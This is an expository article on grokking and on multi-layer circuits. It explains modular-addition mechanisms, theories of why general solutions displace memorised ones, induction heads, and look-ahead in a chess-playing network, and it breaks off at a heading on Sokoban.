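Wang and colleagues' network learned to chain facts only long after it had memorised its training examples. Researchers understand this delay best in smaller networks that learn arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers. The general method these networks learn is simple enough that researchers can find it in the weights, then check when it appeared during training.

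### A million updates to fill in a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered the effect while training small transformers to complete tables. Each table gave the result of one operation for every pair of symbols, and the network saw some of the entries and had to fill in the rest. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes before 6.

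The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols. Power and colleagues trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations, and it got nearly all of these right within 1,000 updates. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about update 100,000, and it needed close to a million updates to get nearly all of them right.

The delay was longer when the network trained on less data. When it trained on 25% to 30% of a table for combining reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With larger shares, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. The network never generalised on one complicated operation, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

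Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to the training, but the million-update run did not use it. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. They suspect that sudden instabilities in training have a similar effect when networks grok without any of these.

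### Addition by rotation

Power and colleagues noticed that a network trained on modular addition sometimes arranged the numbers in a ring. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the ring does by studying the one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. Each transformer takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs a logit for each possible answer $c$.

The network first turns each number into points on circles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 1 moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn. Adding 113 makes $k$ full turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 share the same point. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network in the study used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

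Adding the numbers now means adding the angles. The network has only sines and cosines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the two angles, then

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

Both identities contain products of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$. A fixed matrix can't compute such products, but attention can, because it multiplies the values it copies by weights that also depend on the input. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four attention heads computed these products approximately, and the MLP did the rest. The other two heads mainly strengthened the signal.

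The last step compares the result with every possible answer. If $C = w_k c$ is the angle of a possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

for each $c$ and add up the values for the five frequencies, with a weight for each. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

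### 100 + 50 by hand

Modulo 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. The number 100 therefore lands at 140.2 degrees, after twelve full turns, and 50 lands at 70.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give

$$\cos: (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) = -0.864$$
$$\sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) = -0.504$$

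These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, the angle of 37 on this circle. For $c = 37$, the readout is therefore $(-0.864)^2 + (-0.504)^2 = 1$.

One frequency is not enough to single out 37, because other numbers score almost as high. At frequency 14, adding 8 turns the point to within about 3 degrees of a full circle, so 45 scores 0.998. A network that used only this circle would need extremely precise weights to separate 37 from 45. But the circles for frequencies 35 and 52 place these two numbers far apart. The table shows the scores if all five frequencies count equally, which simplifies the real network.

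| Possible answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 53 and 21 (each 16 away from 37) score highest, but only about half as high as the correct answer.

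### Does the network really do this?

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Keeping those frequencies and removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also found that the output depends on ten directions in the MLP, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

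Most individual neurons fitted the account too. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency captured more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%.

The frequencies seem to be arbitrary. Four more networks with the same design, trained from different random weights, each used three or four frequencies, but not the same ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen in a simpler two-layer network. During training, the frequency with the best combination of a large starting size and well-aligned starting weights comes to dominate each neuron, as its lead over the others grows exponentially. The random starting weights therefore largely determine which version of the algorithm a network learns.

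### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the sudden rise in accuracy. The restricted loss is the error after deleting everything from the logits except the five key frequencies. It is low only if the general circuit already works. The excluded loss is the error on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Deleting them barely affects a network that has memorised those examples, because its memorised answers are spread over all frequencies. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network has begun to rely on the general circuit even for examples it had memorised.

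| Phase | Updates | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Circuit formation lasts 8,000 updates, during which the network gets every training example right and almost every new one wrong. Over this period it shifts from memorising the training examples to using a general circuit, and the sum of its squared weights falls. The general circuit is largely complete before accuracy on new examples jumps.

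The network still gets new sums wrong at this stage because the memorised solution is still active. That solution gives the right answers on the training pairs, but on any other pair its contribution to the logits is close to noise and can outweigh the general circuit's. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies partway through training, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the intact network. During cleanup, weight decay permanently removes the memorised solution by shrinking its weights, which the network no longer needs. The sum of squared weights drops sharply as test accuracy rises.

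All five networks finished memorising after around 1,400 updates, but circuit formation and cleanup took different lengths of time in each. The two measures depend on hindsight, because the researchers chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. They report that a version without hindsight, which removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss, gives broadly similar curves.

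He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but they count memorisation as one and split generalisation into two, with weight decay first pruning the leftover noise and refining the features. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and argues that grokking sharpens a correct algorithm that is present in rough form from early on. The researchers extracted the wave patterns from the weights of networks that scored 0.40% on modular addition, and the idealised networks they built from those patterns scored 95.8%. This may overstate the case, because some of the accuracy may come from the clean form of the algorithm that the researchers supplied. But the result fits the falling restricted loss, and both findings make it unlikely that the network first finds the solution when its accuracy jumps.

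### Clocks and pizzas

Training can also produce circuits other than the one Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight, which prevents it from multiplying. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy on new sums and usually placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used those circles differently to compute the sum.

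The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the method described above, adding the angles as a clock does when 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks with fixed attention seemed to average the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies near the centre, in the direction midway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 8 and 5 lies on the opposite side of the centre, in the direction midway between 6 and 7. Both are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 o'clock. The network therefore only has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, and these lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza.

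This method needs absolute values where the clock method needs products. An absolute value is easy for an MLP, since $|x|$ is just $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. But the method struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, as do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The logit for the right answer should therefore shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, by the factor

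$$\left|\cos\left(w_k(a-b)/2\right)\right|.$$

Zhong and colleagues found this factor in the fixed-attention networks. When they kept only one of a network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. The networks used several circles, which compensates for the weakness because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

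To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, which the researchers attribute to the greater capacity of a wide network's MLP. One very wide network learned the pizza method with fully ordinary attention, although it took several attempts to get one that did. Training seems to have settled on whichever method the network's strongest parts could easily carry out.

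Later work disputes that clock and pizza networks use two different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm and differ only in the details. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the inputs to the MLP formed the same flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. This also casts doubt on the multiplication step in Nanda and colleagues' account, though the rotation, the readout and the order of events don't depend on that step.

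### What grokking says about speed

In grokking, the early and late solutions sit in the same layer, and a forward pass takes the same amount of computation before, during and after the switch between them. A preference for solutions that run faster therefore couldn't have caused either the early memorising or the later switch, even though grokking looks like a switch from a quick solution to a slow one. Comparing the clock and pizza solutions can't show such a preference either, since both fit in one layer, and if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, there was no choice between them.

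When a network groks, its solution becomes shorter to describe. Writing down the memorised answers to the 3,831 or so training pairs takes about 26,000 bits. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits, and the rest of the general method is a formula that stays the same whichever frequencies the network uses. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) found a similar drop in real networks, estimating their complexity by how far it could compress them with a small loss of accuracy. On modular multiplication, complexity rose while a network memorised, then fell sharply as it generalised. A network trained without regularisation never generalised and stayed complex.

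Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, based on the number of linear pieces that make up a network's function. They prefer it to the size of the weights partly because it can be interpreted as information or computation. This is a drawback for the question of speed, because a network with fewer pieces is simpler in both senses, and a fall in the measure can't show which one matters. Nor does a fall in the measure shorten the forward pass.

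Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. Linear regression has no layers, so grokking there can't come from finding a solution that uses fewer of them. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity.

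The fact that networks memorise first is also weak evidence that training favours fast solutions. When the training set held at least 60% of the possible pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately, with no gap between training and test loss. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise had to limit training to 20% of the pairs modulo 97 to produce a delay. Adding examples doesn't change how long either solution takes to run, but it changes which one the network shows first. This is probably because memorising more examples takes more training, while every extra example reinforces the same general circuit. Once a network has both solutions, weight decay favours whichever reaches a low loss with smaller weights.

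A one-layer network can't learn a deep solution, so experiments on one-layer networks can't reveal a bias toward shallow ones. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with two to four layers, and only 6% to 12% of them placed the numbers on circles, compared with 34% of the one-layer networks. The researchers left the deeper networks' other methods for later study, so it isn't known whether those methods use the extra layers to take more steps in sequence.

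## Why does the general solution displace the memorised one?

A network that has memorised its training examples already gets them all right, so correcting mistakes can't explain why training replaces the memorised solution with a general one. Varma and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights. Other researchers have produced grokking without weight decay, and even without a neural network, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

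### Larger logits from smaller weights

After memorisation, larger logits keep lowering the loss. Both the general and the memorising circuit can supply them, but one may need smaller weights. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the memorising circuit is given twice the norm of the general one. With their settings, if the right answer's logit is 10 and the 112 wrong answers have logits of 0, the cross-entropy is about 0.005 whichever circuit produced the 10. The penalty on the weights, however, is about 0.12 for the general circuit and 0.46 for the memorising one. Gradient descent can therefore lower the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, although training accuracy stays at 100%.

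On this account, grokking occurs only if the task has a general solution as well as a memorised one, the general solution is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. When Varma and colleagues made the general solution less efficient than the memorised one in their simulation, it never grew and the test loss stayed high.

They also checked in real networks that efficiency depends on the amount of data as they expected. They trained some networks on modular addition with random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on many correct examples, so that those networks relied on the general method. To produce the same logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when trained on more examples, while the general networks needed the same norm regardless of the number of examples. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were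 more efficient than some general ones.

The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. If $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ is the norm the memorising circuit needs to produce a given logit on $D$ examples, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the norm the general circuit needs, then at the critical size

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}})^2 = \frac{\alpha}{2}P_{\text{gen}}^2.$$

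The strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, appears on both sides and cancels. Stronger weight decay may make the switch happen sooner, but it shouldn't change the number of examples needed for the general circuit to displace the memorised one.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

This theory implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair of numbers modulo 113 until they used the general circuit, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs. The general circuit already got the whole subset right, and the networks saw no new examples. But when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, a reversal the researchers call ungrokking.

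The drop came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay tested, as the theory predicts. Most of the other arithmetic tasks gave the same result. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the networks began with a working general circuit and lost it, even though the memorised solution had no head start.

If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might instead end up with a mixture and get only some new examples right. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six clearly showed it. One settled at 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. In one run, accuracy rose to about 55%, stayed there for 10 million passes, then reached 100% as the weight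 norm suddenly dropped. They suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient general circuit.

However, there is no single critical size, because where training starts also affects which circuit the network ends up using. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

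Their theory also does not explain why networks learn the general circuit more slowly, or why grokking can occur without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had already observed. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

### Holding the weights at a fixed size

If weight decay causes grokking by shrinking the weights, then keeping the weights from shrinking should delay or stop grokking. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this on addition modulo 59. They trained networks normally and recorded the weight norm at which each one grokked. This norm was nearly the same across different amounts of training data and learning rates (the size of each update). They then repeated the training, but once the network had memorised its examples, they rescaled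 all the weights at every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

| Fixed norm, as a multiple of the normal value | Updates until grokking, MLP | Updates until grokking, one-layer transformer without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so their weights didn't need to shrink to a particular size first. But each increase of 0.15 times the normal norm made grokking take about three times as long in the MLP and about ten times as long in the transformer. At 1.30 times the normal norm, the MLP took about 28,000 updates, so a researcher who stopped at 20,000 would have concluded that it never groks. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon undid the change.

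These results fit the idea of circuit efficiency, since a network with a fixed total norm can still get larger logits by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the general one. However, they don't show that this happened, because Khanh and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits.

The effect was much weaker in a transformer with LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. Fixing the norm, or overall size, of any one group of weights in that transformer delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. Most large language models have a similar step, so the size of their weights may be of little use for predicting when they generalise.

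A companion paper, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), derives how long grokking should take when the norm is free to shrink. For plain gradient descent, if $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, and $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ the weights after memorising and after generalising, the delay grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}.$$

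Doubling weight decay should therefore halve the delay. The paper reports that 293 training runs fit this pattern well. Together with ungrokking, this suggests that the strength of weight decay determines how quickly the network switches, and the amount of data determines which solution it ends up with.

The norm may still not be the immediate cause. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), from the same group, compared networks with matched norms and found that a different quantity, a measure of how the network's representation is organised, was a more direct sign that generalisation was about to begin. Khanh and colleagues also cite experiments by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties favouring other kinds of simple weights, such as weights that are mostly zero, produced grokking even though the norm often grew.

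### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. They distinguish two ways a network can learn. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Here $f(w,x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $w$ the current weights and $w_0$ the random starting weights. The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ is a fixed list of features of the input, and training only changes how the network combines them, whereas in rich training the features also change. On this account, a network groks if it first fits its training data with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

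Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the target is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. The network's starting features mostly suit linear functions. If its features stay fixed, the number of examples it needs to generalise grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. If they can change, it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this is on the order of 10,000 examples compared with 100. Between these two amounts, the network can generalise only after its features change. In their experiments, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function to the data, then fell as its weights lined up with the target.

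The experiment used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm increased. Kumar and colleagues saw the same with addition modulo 23, but they trained on 90% of the 529 pairs, which left only about 50 for testing.

Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay directly by rescaling the network's output. If the output is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. Reducing this constant, while keeping the norm of the starting weights the same, made grokking disappear in networks that classified handwritten digits and almost disappear in the kind of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. They conclude that large starting weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy, and that the norm itself isn't fundamental.

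Later work has developed this account. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of a badly initialised network, which would generalise at once if training started in the rich regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends in the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the general one, and interprets weight decay as triggering or speeding up this transition. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since weight decay may be one reason the features change. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considered the causal link between norm and generalisation unclear.

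### When rounding stops the learning

If networks can grok without weight decay, it is puzzling that they so often fail to. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many of these failures to rounding errors. A network turns its logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the right answer $y$ the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

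Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. If the right answer's logit is 17 higher than another, the other answer's term is about 0.00000004 times as large, and it is lost to rounding when the computer adds the two. Once this happens to every wrong answer, the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer's logit is then 0, so the example no longer pushes the network to improve. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

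The logits get this large because, after a network has memorised its training examples, most of each update scales up the existing weights. With small datasets, collapse can occur before the network has improved at all on new examples.

Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation with several changes to training. The more precisely the softmax stored its numbers, the further networks generalised before they got stuck. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks then grokked without weight decay on tasks where they normally don't, including modular addition with 40% of the pairs, while their weight norm increased substantially.

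Removing the part of each update that only scales the weights let networks generalise without a long period of memorisation first. In one case, a network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same direction, which would explain why it usually helps. It starts to help only once the penalty for larger weights exceeds the gain from larger logits, so the network still memorises first.

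The delay also depends on how the task presents its inputs. Modular addition experiments usually give each number its own input, so 113 numbers take 113 inputs. When Prieto and colleagues kept the arithmetic the same but represented each number by a random 14-digit binary code, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay.

Rounding doesn't explain everything Kumar and colleagues found, because they trained some networks with squared error, which doesn't reward ever larger logits. But Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in such settings without regularisation, so slow feature learning alone may not be enough to make deeper networks generalise.

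Weight decay can also hinder generalisation. *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained with it on modular arithmetic reached perfect test accuracy, but their accuracy then swung between nearly 100% and less than 5%. With weight decay ten times as strong, they learned neither the training examples nor the general rule. Rescaling every gradient to the same size made training more stable.

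### The same jump without a network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced the sudden jump without gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts an answer by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. This measure of similarity is normally fixed, so the machine can't learn features. Their method changes the measure by fitting the training data exactly, finding which input directions most affect the predictions, giving those directions more weight, and fitting the data again.

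On arithmetic modulo 61, the model had zero training loss after every round. For about the first eight rounds, its loss on new examples hardly changed and its accuracy stayed near zero, but accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, a pattern developed gradually in the weights given to the inputs: in the part that relates the two numbers to each other, each row became a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. When Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine random features with this pattern from the start, it learned the task easily. They also give theoretical evidence that the resulting model adds numbers with the same wave-based method that researchers had proposed for neural networks.

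This experiment had no weight decay and no training errors to correct, so better features were enough to produce the jump. Networks may not grok for the same reason, because this method changes the features by a fixed rule at every round, while a network has to learn them by gradient descent.

### Grokking in large language models

Large language models see most of their training text only once, so they can't grok by going over the same small dataset many times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report a form of grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative blocks and activates only some of them for a given input.

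Li and colleagues compared ten saved versions of the model from different points in training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding, commonsense and specialist questions. They then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and paired each group with similar test questions. The model generalised at different times for different groups. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later.

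Different texts also increasingly passed through similar sequences of blocks, even after the model's loss on those texts had settled. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from processing each example separately to processing examples in shared ways.

The evidence for grokking is weak. The study mainly examined test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and it grouped them by when this began. Accuracy on such a group will rise even if the model improves steadily overall. Low loss on a text also doesn't prove that the model had memorised it, since the model may not have seen it yet. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute such cases to the model combining what it has learned from other data, which earlier studies might have called generalisation. The delay is also between changes in two different measures, the loss on predicting text and the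 accuracy on benchmark questions. The comparison doesn't identify a memorising circuit that a general one replaced.

The results are better evidence that a model's internal processing keeps changing after its loss on particular texts has settled. Varma and colleagues also give a reason not to expect one sharp improvement in a language model. Modular addition has only a memorised solution and a much more efficient general one, but language involves many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly a network learns them, so improvements would overlap.

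### What the switch depends on

The experiments differ in whether they needed an explicit penalty on the weights.

| Result | Weight penalty used | What the experiment changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed generalisation with squared error (Kumar and colleagues) | no | how much the features move early in training |
| Delayed generalisation with cross-entropy (Prieto and colleagues) | no | a softmax that avoids rounding errors |
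| Sudden generalisation in a kernel machine (Mallinar and colleagues) | no | the features, after each exact fit |
| Return to memorisation on less data (Varma and colleagues) | yes | the number of training examples |

The delay can therefore come from slow feature learning alone. Ungrokking is harder to explain that way, because the network has already learned the right features and fits the smaller dataset perfectly. Something must push it away from a working solution. The size of the weights each solution needs explains both the direction of the change and why the threshold hardly depends on the strength of weight decay. None of these researchers tested whether ungrokking also occurs without a weight penalty.

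The explanations concern the size of the weights, how far the features move, rounding errors and the directions to which predictions are most sensitive, and none involves running time. Ungrokking is also hard to reconcile with a preference for faster solutions, because training that favoured the general circuit for its speed should have kept it when the dataset shrank.

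## When do networks learn circuits that span several layers?

Unlike the one-layer networks used to study grokking, some language models and game-playing networks contain circuits that need several layers. The best understood of these circuits in language models copies repeated text.

### A copying circuit with two steps

After the text "Orla Finch sang while Orla", with each word as one token, "Finch" is a good guess for the next word, even for a reader who has never seen the name before. Transformers can make this guess with a pair of attention heads in different layers, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes.

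An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. In an early layer, one head copies information from each token to the next one, which marks every position with its predecessor:

| Position | Token | Mark added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orla | none |
| 2 | Finch | preceded by Orla |
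| 3 | sang | preceded by Finch |
| 4 | while | preceded by sang |
| 5 | Orla | preceded by while |

In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, forms its query from the current token, "Orla", and compares it with these marks. Position 2 matches, so the head copies the token there by raising the logit of "Finch".

All the heads in a layer read the same input, so the second head can't use a mark that the first head adds in that layer. In a one-layer network, the key at position 2 depends only on "Finch" and its place in the text. Such a network can still connect "Orla" with "Finch", but only through an association stored in its weights, and it needs a separate one for every pair of tokens. The two-layer circuit covers all 2.5 billion pairs in a 50,000-token vocabulary with one rule.

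Olsson and colleagues tested whether the missing mark was really the obstacle. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the previous position into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text much as deeper models do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. So the architecture stops an ordinary one-layer model from learning the circuit, and training produces the circuit once it fits in one layer.

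### An abrupt change early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 for the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. For large models, this rise came 1% to 2% of the way through training.

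Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. The change made the models better at completing repeats of "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

The evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning gets weaker as models get larger. Olsson and colleagues graded it themselves:

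| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from removing heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In models with MLPs, the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret because MLPs and attention working together could produce some of this ability. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models. They also had only about 15 saved versions of each, so two changes that seem to happen together could easily be separate events.

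"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also raises the possibility that models learn to chain layers in general at the point when induction heads form, and that several kinds of multi-layer circuit form together. That would weaken the case for induction heads as the source of in-context learning. It matters less for the question of depth, since either way models build circuits that span layers early in training, as soon as these circuits start to reduce the loss.

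However, at least one small network learned a shallower method first. According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads helped lower the loss early in training, perhaps through stored associations like "Orla" and "Finch". By the end of training, cutting those heads' direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

### Looking ahead in chess

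An induction circuit needs two steps. A network that looks several moves ahead in chess, as players do, could need many more. It could also choose moves without looking ahead, by learning which moves tend to be good in positions that look a certain way.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass and still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes tokens, so researchers can test which squares matter at which layer.

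The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To choose the first move well, Leela should need information about the third. The researchers altered the board slightly, so that Leela's choice changed but the smaller network was hardly affected. They then used activation patching, replacing Leela's internal state at a single square with its state from the altered board.

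In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most. In the middle layers it was the destination of the third move (h4 in the example), and in the late layers it was the destination of the first move. Replacing the third-move square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

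The researchers also found a head in layer 12 that often moves information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's 4,095 other connections to zero did much less. Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third-move square, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where the winning line continued beyond the third move.

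This is good evidence of a sequential computation, because the information passes through the third move before it reaches the first, and breaking the link changes the answer. It doesn't show how often the network looks ahead, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately kept puzzles that probably require it. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line, though this varies strongly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

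### Planning in Sokoban

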